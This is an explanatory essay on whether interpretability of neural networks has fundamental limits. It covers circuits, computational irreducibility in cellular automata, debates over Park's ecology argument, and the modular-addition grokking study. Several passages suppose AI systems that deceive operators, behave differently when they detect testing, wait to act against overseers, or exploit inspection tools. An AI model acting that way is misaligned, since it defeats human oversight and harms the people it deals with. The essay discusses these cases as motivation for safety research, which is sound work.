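# Is There a Fundamental Limit to What Interpreting Neural Networks Can Reveal?

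## What is being interpreted, and what a limit could mean

Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Engineers choose a network's overall design and a training procedure, but they don't write the rules it follows. Training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by working backwards from its weights to the computations they carry out, in terms a person can follow. Many researchers in the field hope to use such explanations to check whether an AI system is safe. Some critics hold that there is a limit to what this work can explain, and that the limit comes from the nature of neural networks rather than from the methods being new.

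### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its units, the neurons, sit in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a fixed number, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces every negative sum with zero. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

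a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The fixed numbers, w₁ to wₙ and b, are weights. Training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs match the examples, and after that they stay the same for every input. The result, a, is an activation, a number the network computes while processing one input. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has over 60 million weights, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, and today's large language models have many billions.

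A small example shows how the arithmetic can add up to something recognisable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and predicts the next one. In Python, quoted text may open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. One of the models reliably predicts the correct closing mark, and the researchers traced how it does so.

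The first step uses two neurons in the earliest layer. One, which the researchers named a "quote detector", has a positive activation on any opening quotation mark. The other, a "quote type classifier", is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later layer contains an attention head, a component that scores each earlier place in the text and copies information to the current place, mostly from the places with the highest scores. This head uses the quote detector for its scores, which leads it to the opening mark, and it copies the type classifier's value from there. The model predicts a double mark if that value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

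A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this token is an opening quotation mark." The two neurons, the attention head and the connections between them form a circuit, which is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable piece of its computation. The whole diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

It is this clean because Gao and colleagues built the network to be readable. In their sparsest models they forced all but about one in a thousand weights to zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections. The smallest circuits they found for the same simple tasks in an ordinary "dense" network of similar ability were roughly 16 times larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large share of the weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, which is not true of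 dense networks. It also reports that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

In dense networks, a single neuron often activates strongly for several seemingly unrelated things. The usual hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, presents this only as a hypothesis. A feature would then be a direction rather than a single neuron. If the activations at some layer are a list of d numbers, h, a feature corresponds to another such list, φ, and the dot product φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for very many more at nearly right angles, so a network can represent extra features with some interference between them.

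### What a finished explanation would contain

An explanation of how the network handles quotation marks has to name the features, show how the weights compute each one from what came before, and show how the features combine to produce the output. It also needs evidence that nothing else in the network matters for the task. Gao and colleagues froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, and the network still did the task. When they removed the circuit's few nodes and left the rest alone, performance collapsed.

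Even this explanation is limited, since the researchers vouch for it only on the prompts of their own task, not on all Python code. The two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of them, and the explanation doesn't cover the other 32. The team wrote 20 such tasks and worked through the circuits for three of them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per task.

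A finished explanation of a network would do the same for everything the network does. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends that goal but admits that nobody has a watertight definition of "full understanding". Gao proposes two ways to measure progress. In the first, researchers use written explanations of the features to predict the activations, replace the real activations with the predicted ones, and check whether the network still performs. In the second, they use stricter interventions than the freezing described above to check that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strongest versions of such tests that Gao could think of, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones.

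An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network does, and completely faithful if it matches on every input. "What the network does" can mean its outputs or the steps by which it reaches them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) builds this distinction into its definitions. For example, the explanation "it closes each string with the kind of mark that opened it" describes the outputs correctly but doesn't mention the two neurons.

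### Full access, little understanding

Researchers can examine a neural network far more completely than most scientists can examine what they study. A neuroscientist can record only a small share of a brain's cells, with noise, in animals that all differ from one another. A commenter on Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) contrasted this with a researcher who has a copy of a network and can read every weight and activation at once without error, change any of them at will, and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. The researcher may also know the training data and the exact rule by which training changed the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this access to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom individually.

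Still, nobody understands the network, even though its weights describe it completely and accurately. Anyone with a copy can calculate the output for a given input by doing all the arithmetic, but the weights don't directly show why the network produced that output or what it would produce in situations nobody has tried. If there is a fundamental limit, it must therefore lie in turning this complete description into a usable one, rather than in measurement.

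### The objection and the reply

The objection is roughly that a network's abilities come from the joint action of an enormous number of weights that no one designed, and that any account short enough for a person to use must leave out most of what makes the network behave as it does. On this view, interpretability will produce fragments, some of them useful, but never an understanding that would let anyone vouch for the system. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reports that he often meets a version of this objection, in which faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are no use to us.

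The standard reply is that a network runs some algorithm, and whoever understands the algorithm can predict what the network will do, even on inputs nobody has tried. This reply assumes that networks have a mechanistic description humans can understand, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) identifies as the field's guiding belief. Potts adds that networks should be easier to study than living things, which biologists continue to study, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

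I find both statements too loosely worded to judge.

 "Predict" can mean two different things, and "limit" at least six.

### Exact and coarse prediction

Exact prediction means saying which output a network will give for a particular input. We can always do this by running the network. Getting the same answer with less computation is harder and more interesting.

Coarse prediction means predicting whether a network's behaviour has some general property, without predicting each output. Another commenter on Park's essay gave the example of the chess program AlphaZero: someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win, though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Most questions people have about the safety of an AI system are of this kind, such as whether it deceives its users or behaves differently when it is being tested.

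A coarse claim about a network can still be hard to establish. A few hundred trials will support the claim that the network closes most strings correctly, for strings like those tested. But the claim that it never reveals a password covers every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of just ten tokens, so nobody can test them all. Trials also provide little evidence about behaviour out of distribution, that is, on inputs unlike those in the network's training and tests, where understanding the mechanism would be most useful.

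### Six claims under one name

People who speak of a fundamental limit may mean any of the following claims. Most of them could be true even if the others were false.

*Nobody can predict a network without running it.* A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less computation than running it. Park argued that future AI systems, together with the environments they act in, will plausibly have this property. In its basic form, the claim is about how much computation exact prediction takes, so it could hold even for someone who understood every weight.

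One possible limit is that a faithful explanation must be too long. The standard measure of length here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Length is different from the amount of work involved, since a three-line program can run for years, while a telephone directory is very long but takes seconds to consult. A commenter on Leo Gao's essay expressed the worry about length informally, saying that reality is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and no human can hold it all.

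A limit could mean that nobody can compute the explanation, even if a short and faithful one exists. Every general method of finding it might take longer than anyone could wait, or no method might give the right answer for every network. Theorems of this kind usually concern the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of a problem, rather than the instances researchers meet in practice.

One possible limit is that a network contains no simple algorithm to find. Training favours correct outputs however the network produces them, so a network might be a large collection of special-case rules that happen to work. A faithful explanation would then be long, but it can also be long when the algorithm is simple. For example, a program that looks up answers in an encyclopedia follows a very simple algorithm, but a complete description of the program has to include the encyclopedia. Whether trained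 networks are collections of special-case rules is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between behaviours within a single network.

*Several explanations fit equally well.* An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. Barez and colleagues warn that more than one mechanism can account for the same behaviour and agree with all the causal evidence. The choice between rival explanations matters for prediction if they predict different behaviour on some untested input. Otherwise, it matters only to someone who wants to know which steps the network actually takes.

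*People cannot grasp the concepts.* A network might run a short algorithm that researchers could find and confirm, but that operates on quantities no human has a word for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and explicitly allow for concepts with no natural human description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the claim that people can understand what networks learn as a conjecture on which the whole field depends. This would be a limit of human understanding, and other interpreters, including other machines, might not share it.

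### Limits in principle and in practice

A limit in principle would remain even if researchers had unlimited time and the best possible methods. A limit in practice comes from the time, money and methods they have now. Barez and colleagues note that training one current tool for tracing circuits on a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips. That is a serious obstacle, but the cost of such computation tends to fall.

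It is not always obvious which sort of limit a problem reflects. Barez and colleagues discuss three shortcomings of mechanistic work: its explanations are often incomplete, its methods scale poorly, and finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. They call these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". Later in the same survey, they suggest that the incompleteness may have a fundamental cause, since any translation of a network's scattered computations into a model that humans can read loses information. The two passages are compatible if the first is about how much information is lost today and the second is about some loss being unavoidable. In that case, it matters a great deal how much information an explanation can lose before it stops being useful for a given purpose.

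A limit may also apply to some networks and not others. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, grants that a network's weights could in principle hide deceptive behaviour so well that no feasible method would find it. Cryptography gives good reason to believe that someone could construct such a network. Vaintrob denies that this argument extends to the networks that training produces, which are a special class and, in Vaintrob's view, much less cryptic. The criticism Vaintrob takes most seriously concerns timing rather than impossibility. It is that dangerous AI systems may arrive before the methods are good enough to examine them.

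## The argument that a network must be run to be predicted

The claim that nobody can predict a network without running it comes from the study of much simpler programs. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, introduced the idea of computational irreducibility in work on cellular automata. The simplest of these consist of a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and the rule must give a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

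### Two cellular automata

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. If black is 1 and white is 0, the colour of the cell at position x after one step is

a₁(x) = a₀(x−1) + a₀(x+1) (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that 1 + 1 counts as 0. Applying the rule a second time gives

a₂(x) = a₀(x−2) + 2a₀(x) + a₀(x+2) = a₀(x−2) + a₀(x+2) (mod 2).

The middle term appears twice, so it drops out, and two steps have the same effect as one step with neighbours two places away. By the same reasoning, four steps are equivalent to one step with neighbours four places away, and 1,024 steps to one with neighbours 1,024 places away. A cell's colour after 1,024 steps can therefore be found by looking up two cells in the starting row, while working it out step by step would take more than half a million updates. If the number of steps isn't a power of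 two, the calculation takes a few of these larger jumps. For example, 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so it takes six jumps, and the answer depends on 64 starting cells.

Rule 30 looks only slightly more complicated. A cell takes the colour of its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. But this condition prevents the cancellation that makes Rule 90 easy to predict. If the first row has a single black cell, the column that starts at that cell and runs straight down is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no visible pattern.

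*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered money for proofs about this column. It doesn't become periodic in the first billion steps, but nobody had shown that it never does. The prize question closest to irreducibility, as listed in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*, was whether the work of computing the nth cell must grow at least in proportion to n. Nobody had proved this by 2019 either, so even the standard example of a process without a shortcut was only a conjecture. Running Rule 30 for n steps takes on the order of n² updates, so a proof that the work must grow at least in proportion to n would still allow a very large shortcut.

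A process that looks complicated may still have a shortcut. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, a philosophical analysis of irreducibility, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) gives Rule 90 as an example of the random-looking class of rules that Wolfram says have no shortcut, but the calculation above is a shortcut for Rule 90. Tabatabaei Ghomi also points out that Wolfram never specified what counts as a step of computation. Others' more careful definitions compare how fast the work grows as a process gets longer. Their guarantee that no method is faster holds only as the length goes to infinity, so over any finite stretch one method may still be faster than another whose work grows at the same rate.

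This matters for neural networks because a network passes each token through a fixed number of layers and then stops. A definition about ever-longer processes hardly applies to a single pass. It fits better when a system acts over thousands of steps, each depending on what happened before, which is the case Peter S. Park had in mind.

### Park's argument from ecology

*The limited upside of interpretability* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Park expected deep learning to produce AGI and thought biology was the best guide to how predictable it would be, since evolution and training both produce intricate structures that nobody designed.

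Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without working through every day in between, but ecologists can't do the same for an ecosystem. Park took the reasons from a paper by Beckage and colleagues on the limits of ecological prediction: it is hard to say in advance which features of a habitat will matter, species affect one another in complicated ways, and organisms can create new conditions. For instance, nobody can reliably predict what an invasive species will do to its new habitat. Ecologists can often explain the damage afterwards, but Beckage and colleagues say these explanations may not help with the next prediction.

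Park argued that the same three things will probably be true of an advanced AI system together with its environment. If they are, the most efficient way to predict what the system will do is to run it in that exact environment, and inspecting its internals won't be quicker. Researchers can't run it that way when they don't know the environment in advance.

Only coarse prediction remains possible. An ecologist may be able to predict the overall mix of trees in a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap. Park's favourite success is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about equal numbers of male and female offspring. The prediction is precise and holds for many species, but it concerns a single trait, and Park thinks such successes are rare. The practical advice that follows is to rely on simple safety measures that don't require anyone to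 understand an AI system's internals, such as restricting what the system can do.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the whole system to its parts. The ecological reasons suggest that it will be hard to predict how an organism and its surroundings will change each other, but they don't imply that knowing how the organism works is no help. A biologist who knows that a certain frog can't survive in salt water can predict that it won't colonise the sea, even if the rest of its ecology is irreducible.

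### The Human Brain Project

Park cited the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain, as a warning. By Park's account, it cost $1.6 billion, nearly a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it within a year, and it failed because the brain is computationally irreducible.

That diagnosis doesn't fit, because the project was trying to build a simulation from individual neurons, and the way to find out what an irreducible process does is to simulate it step by step. Irreducibility would have been a reason to choose that approach. In a newspaper interview that Park quoted, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan called the goal "radically premature", an objection to its timing. The same newspaper report said that the project had sidelined the scientists who study thought and behaviour, and that this had caused much of the anger.

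A brain simulation can only be as accurate as the description of the brain it is built from, and neuroscientists don't have a complete description. AI researchers have a complete description of every network they train, and can run it. The failure of the Human Brain Project is therefore some evidence that brains are hard to describe, and perhaps that very detailed science can waste a lot of money, but we can infer little from it about what researchers could learn from a network they can already run perfectly.

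Park anticipated part of this reply and argued that better access would speed up progress only moderately, because it does not remove irreducibility. This is true, but it matters only if irreducibility was what held neuroscience back.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had worked in neuroscience, was the commenter who contrasted full access to a network with the neuroscientist's partial view of a brain. Millidge saw speed as the practical benefit, since a single experiment on mice can take months. Millidge also doubted that one expensive failure reveals much about neuroscience, where researchers had learned a great deal in the previous 20 years, and suspected that the failure was due to ordinary mismanagement and hype.

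### Wolfram on machine learning

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, Wolfram applies irreducibility to training. To see what training produces, he replaced neural networks with cellular automata, which are easier to draw and inspect. In one experiment, he looked for a rule whose pattern would survive exactly 40 steps and then die out. The cells had three possible colours, so each rule had 27 entries. A program changed one entry at random, discarded the change if it took the pattern further from the target, and repeated this until it succeeded.

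The search worked, and different runs found quite different rules. None of them seemed to Wolfram to follow a clear procedure like one an engineer would write. In another experiment, each cell at each step could follow either of two rules, and the target was a lifetime of 50 steps. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by hand, with a single instance of the second rule in the right place. Random search usually found a complicated solution instead.

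Wolfram concludes from these and similar experiments that machine learning picks out, from all the complicated things programs can do, a computation that happens to give the right results, rather than building a structured mechanism. He thinks researchers may find pockets of order in that computation but shouldn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does.

The experiments show that a search which rewards only results can settle on a messy solution even when a tidy one exists. They don't show how often this happens in real networks. Wolfram's search made random changes to small, discrete systems, whereas neural network training follows the slope of the error, and Wolfram judged whether there was a mechanism mostly by looking at pictures of the result. The quotation-mark circuit came out of ordinary error-driven training and follows a procedure that anyone can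 state, though its network was under heavy pressure to be readable. Wolfram's claim is also closer to "there is no simple algorithm inside" than to "nobody can predict the output without running it". These claims differ because a tangled program can have a predictable output, while Rule 30 is a very simple program whose output nobody knows how to predict.

### Coarse facts from fine details

Most of the people who replied to Park agreed that nobody will predict the exact actions of an advanced AI system without running it, but they disagreed about what follows. The AI safety researcher Erik Jenner, who gave the example of AlphaZero, wrote that the point of interpretability is to use fine-grained knowledge of a network to make coarse-grained predictions. For example, researchers might find a computation inside an AI system that seems to check whether the system is still in a test environment.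 If they changed the computation's result and the system started trying to defraud the simulated people it was dealing with, they would have learned something very important about the system without predicting any sentence it would write.

Jenner called this story unrealistically optimistic but said that nothing in Park's argument ruled it out. That seems right, because irreducibility limits how quickly anyone can get the whole outcome of a process, and answering "does it behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it?" requires only a small part of the outcome.

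The AlphaZero example shows that a coarse prediction can be easy when an exact one is hard, but it doesn't show that looking inside a system is the way to get the coarse one. Most people who expect AlphaZero to win expect it because they have seen it win, and they would expect the same if they knew nothing about how it works. Jenner also imagined a chess program consisting of one large network that had learned to search through possible moves. If researchers could establish from its weights that it searches ahead and gives high scores to positions in which it is clearly winning, they could guess from this mechanism that it plays well, before it had played a game.

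Park preferred to get coarse predictions from behaviour, and gave a good example from evolution. Evolution selects animals for having surviving descendants, but it gave them a drive to have sex. Birth control made the difference obvious, because people who use it satisfy the drive without producing descendants. Biologists learned this almost entirely by watching behaviour. They still know very little about which genes produce the sex drive, and couldn't have inferred it from a genome. Park expected a network's intention to deceive to be at least as hard to infer from its weights.

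Jenner replied that observing behaviour works worst for detecting deception. A system waiting for a good moment to act against its operators will behave well until then. To expose it, the operators would have to convince it that the moment had come, and a capable system might not be fooled. Park's proposal to run dangerous systems in something like a high-security biology laboratory would make the experiment safer but wouldn't solve this problem. Millidge added that running such a system is itself a risk, and that researchers can examine its weights before running it.

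### Matters of degree

Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, thought that Park's argument from irreducibility would also rule out the useful simplified models people have of one another. Humans are at least as complicated as any AI system and live in the same unpredictable world, yet they constantly predict one another using rough ideas of what others want, know and usually do. Barnes added that knowing what an agent intends is very useful for the predictions that AI safety needs.

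Park had allowed for coarse models, so the objection works only against the stronger passages of the essay. Barnes also recognised that it's hard to tell what a person intends by examining their brain, but didn't take that to be Park's argument. Park replied that this difficulty was the main point. That changes the argument a good deal, because the difficulty is one of finding the right facts, and it would exist even if brains were computationally reducible.

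Another commenter objected to the concept of computational irreducibility itself, because it treats predictability as a yes-or-no property when it is a matter of degree. The commenter also noticed that Park sometimes asked for predictions that are likely to hold in new conditions and sometimes for predictions that are guaranteed to. Almost no science outside fundamental physics offers guarantees, but chemists still predict new cases fairly well, while ecologists do so fairly badly. It's hard to know in advance which field the study of neural networks will resemble.

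Tabatabaei Ghomi reached much the same conclusion by examining the definitions of irreducibility one at a time. Depending on the definition, irreducibility rules out a method that works for every case, one that stays ahead of the system indefinitely, or one that gives perfectly precise answers. Scientists rarely need any of these. Weather forecasters, for example, score their predictions on a scale that rewards accuracy and penalises unjustified confidence, and a forecast can be very good without a perfect score.

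Precision matters most for neural networks, because losing it can remove irreducibility. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who merged neighbouring cells of an automaton into larger blocks and tracked the blocks. In some automata that count as irreducible cell by cell, the blocks follow a simple rule. For example, Rule 110 can carry out any computation given the right starting row, but its blocks can follow Rule 0, under which every block turns white at the first step and stays white.

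That simplification is dramatic, but "everything turns white" is easy to predict because it leaves out nearly everything that makes Rule 110 interesting. Park's worry that coarse predictions are limited in scope therefore still applies. Whether a coarse prediction is useful depends on whether it keeps the property people care about, and irreducibility doesn't determine that.

Millidge suggested two ways detailed work could lead to useful coarse predictions. One was a theory of what networks tend to learn, similar to the theory that derives the pressure of a gas from the average motion of its molecules. Park doubted this could work, because averaging is reliable only when very many parts mix evenly, and in ecosystems, and probably in networks, particular local interactions matter too much.

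The other was that an AI system might have separable parts. A researcher could then study the part that makes plans and the part that judges outcomes, and ignore details such as how the system represents chairs. Park thought this would help if people designed the parts by hand, but guessed, as a matter of engineering, that a system simple enough to be predictable in new conditions would probably be too simple to be an AGI.

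### What Park conceded

The essay allowed that researchers might achieve a detailed causal understanding of a network "given enough time and computational resources". Park conceded more in the discussion, agreeing with Barnes that models of people's goals and habits make useful predictions, and with Jenner that a very lucky researcher might extract facts that support important coarse predictions. Park also told a commenter who had listed some of the field's results that the rate at which it produces useful, general knowledge is "slow, not zero".

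Park's remaining claim was that interpretability would not advance fast enough to make AGI safe in the time available. Park noted that AI systems' abilities had been improving faster than people's understanding of them, and also worried that an AI system could exploit the tools researchers use to examine it. These may be good reasons to put money and effort elsewhere, but they describe a practical limit. Someone who accepts all of them can still believe that a science of neural networks would eventually succeed.

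### Effects outside the weights

Remmelt Ellen gave a reason besides irreducibility for thinking that the environment defeats interpretability. In December 2022, Ellen argued that mechanistic interpretability is a "non-starter" for making AGI safe in the long run. Researchers inspect a system's internals, but safety depends on the effects those internals have on the world, and the computation inside the system is a tiny part of the chain of events that leads to those effects. Small effects can grow through feedback, pass through people and other machines, and return to the system as new inputs.

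Ellen compared a circuit to the liver. Students first learn that the liver filters toxins from the blood, then that it does many other things, and specialists eventually find that its functions depend so much on the state of the rest of the body that no one could list them all. Similarly, a circuit that does one thing on the inputs researchers have tried may do other things in circumstances they haven't thought of. This is a fair warning about labels such as "quote detector", which describe what a component does in the cases someone has examined. But doctors can predict what will happen when the liver fails without being able to list all its functions.

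Connor Leahy, who then led the AI company Conjecture, made the related argument that an AGI would do much of its thinking outside its own weights, for instance by leaving itself notes, and would keep learning as it worked. Reasoning about such a system would therefore require modeling its environment and how it learns, as well as the network.

A commenter on Ellen's post replied that most of these points apply to every computer program that has inputs and outputs. A program's effects always depend on the world around it, and different code can compute the same function. Programmers do understand some programs well enough to be useful, so an argument that implies they can't must contain a mistake.

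Understanding a mechanism completely is not always enough to predict what it will do. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is below 19°C, turns it off when the room is above 21°C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Someone who knows these rules still can't say whether the heating will be on at noon next Tuesday, because that depends on things outside the thermostat, such as the weather, the insulation and whether anyone opens a window.

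But they can say what the thermostat will do at every temperature, including ones the house has never reached. They also know that it will never turn the heating on in a room at 25°C, whatever the weather. With a weather forecast and a rough idea of how fast the house loses heat, they can make a decent guess about Tuesday as well. They can also account for the feedback. The heating warms the room, which changes what the thermostat measures, so the temperature will stay close to the range from 19 to 21°C as long as it's colder outside and the boiler is powerful enough.

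The mechanism therefore lets us predict what the system will do if it receives a given input. The environment determines which inputs it receives. For a neural network with fixed weights, notes the system wrote earlier are part of the input, and the weights determine how it will respond to them, apart from any randomness its operators add.

Leahy's point about learning is harder to answer. If a thermostat adjusted its own thresholds, a description of today's thresholds might be wrong by next week, and researchers would also need to understand how it adjusts them. The same is true of an AI system whose weights change while it works. Researchers usually know the rule that changes the weights, but Rule 30 shows that they can know a rule without knowing what it will produce. They might have to examine the system again after every substantial change.

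Ellen objected to Jenner that examples like the test-environment check are the easiest possible cases, because the danger can be found inside the system. This objection is also partly right. A house can freeze because the boiler has run out of fuel, and nobody would discover that by studying the thermostat. Similarly, a well-understood AI system could contribute to a disaster through the way many people and other systems respond to it, even if no computation inside it represents that disaster. Interpretability can't rule this out by itself, which is a reason to combine it with knowledge of the environment, just as engineers test a component and then separately consider where it will be used.

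### The inputs nobody has run

Irreducibility hardly matters for predicting what a network will do with one particular input, because running the network once takes so little computation that a shortcut would save very little. A typical language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token it processes. For a model with nine billion weights, that comes to about 18 billion operations per token, which a specialised chip completes in a fraction of a second.

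Having to run the network is a problem because people want to know what it will do on inputs nobody has run. They can't run some of these because the circumstances don't exist yet. Park's example is a world in which someone has broken RSA encryption, which testers with human-level abilities couldn't set up. Other inputs would be easy to run one at a time, but there are far too many to run them all.

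Researchers can check a very small system on every possible input. In Wolfram's experiments, one automaton learned to compute a simple function from starting rows with a single black cell. Wolfram then ran it on every possible starting row, including those with several black cells. The most common result was an entirely white row, which gives no answer, and the next most common were two of the function's actual values. No one could have known this from the training examples, and a language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to run them all.

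Yet we can sometimes know what a system will do in cases that nobody has run, even when the system has no known shortcut. When Rule 30 starts from one black cell, as before, the cell just beyond the pattern's left edge is white. Its left neighbour is also white, and its right neighbour is the black cell at the edge. The rule turns a cell in that position black, so the pattern grows by one black cell on the left at every step, and its left edge is black after any number of steps. A few lines of proof establish this for every step, which no amount of running could do, though they don't help predict the column down the middle.

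Some general properties of a system can therefore be known for certain even if the system is irreducible in the exact sense. It remains open which properties of a neural network are like the edge of Rule 30 and which are like the middle column. Some questions about programs also cannot be answered in every case by any single method, but that limits the computing of general answers, not the speed of running one input.

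A program usually has far too many possible inputs to test, but a programmer who understands its code can often predict how it will behave on all of them after trying at most a few. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, compared neural networks to programs in a 2022 essay for the Transformer Circuits Thread, and he hopes that understanding a network can allow the same kind of prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still lists predicting what networks will do in novel situations as an unsolved problem.

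## How understanding an algorithm allows prediction

Suppose a short program outputs "leap year" for every year divisible by four. The program is slightly wrong, because in the modern calendar a century year is a leap year only if it's divisible by 400. But testing the program on every year from 1901 to 2099 would reveal no mistakes, because the only century year in that range, 2000, was a leap year.

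Someone who has read the program can predict more than the tester can. They know its output for the year 9312, which nobody has tried. They can predict the effect of changing the program. For instance, checking for divisibility by eight instead would make it miss 2028. They know its next mistakes will come in 2100, 2200 and 2300. They can also prove, without checking each year, that it makes exactly three mistakes in every 400 years, so it is right 99.25% of the time.

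The standard reply to the objection is that understanding a neural network's algorithm would let us make the same four kinds of prediction: what it will do on untried inputs, how changing one of its parts will affect it, where it will make errors, and how badly it could perform over all possible inputs.

One of the argument's two premises is that there is an algorithm to find. If the program were just a list of years somebody had typed in, we could learn nothing about 2100 from the entries for 1901 to 2099.

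The other premise is that the account of the algorithm is complete enough for the prediction being made. A claim about all inputs needs a more complete account than a claim about most of them. Suppose the reader overlooked a line that makes the program give the wrong output for 2048. The reader's estimate of the program's average accuracy would be only slightly off, and the prediction about 2100 would still be right, but a guarantee that the program makes no mistakes before 2100 would be false.

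### Addition on a circle

The best-known test of the argument is a network that does addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, with just one layer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking".

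The network learned a method that resembles reading a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hours start again after twelve. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so complete turns don't count.

It begins by converting the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network then combines these values according to the standard identities

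cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb),

which give the position of the sum on the circle. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens only if c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

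To calculate 3 + 5 modulo 7 in this way with the single frequency k = 1, we take w = 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The inputs become

cos(3w) = −0.901, sin(3w) = 0.434

cos(5w) = −0.223, sin(5w) = −0.975,

and the identities give

cos(8w) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(8w) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78.

These are also the cosine and sine of w itself, since 8w is one full turn plus w. The scores are:

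| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The highest score belongs to 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

With 113 possible answers, a single frequency could leave very little margin. If k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny arithmetic error could change the result. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

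### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues found signs of this method throughout the network. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were significant in the weights that convert the inputs, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The functions cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the ten quantities that these weights compute from the activations.

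The researchers then altered parts of the network to test whether the account predicted the effects. Of the 512 neurons, 433 depended mostly on a single frequency. Replacing the activations of these 433 with the values of a simple trigonometric formula raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

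That improvement supports the explanation, but it also means that the network contains leftovers that the formula omits and that make the network's scores slightly worse. The five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the scores, which is enough to predict the network's answers but not its exact scores.

Running this network on all 12,769 inputs takes almost no time, so nobody needed an explanation to find out what it would output. But the explanation did reveal progress during training that the outputs didn't show. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage of training with only the five frequencies. They found that the circular method had been developing since about the 1,400th pass through the data, while the network's performance on pairs it hadn't been trained on stayed poor until after the 9,400th. However, they couldn't have predicted when that performance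 would improve, and they knew which frequencies to look for only because they had already studied the finished network.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in another kind of network, a diffusion model that learned modular addition from pictures. Many image generators use this type of network.

### The Clock and the Pizza

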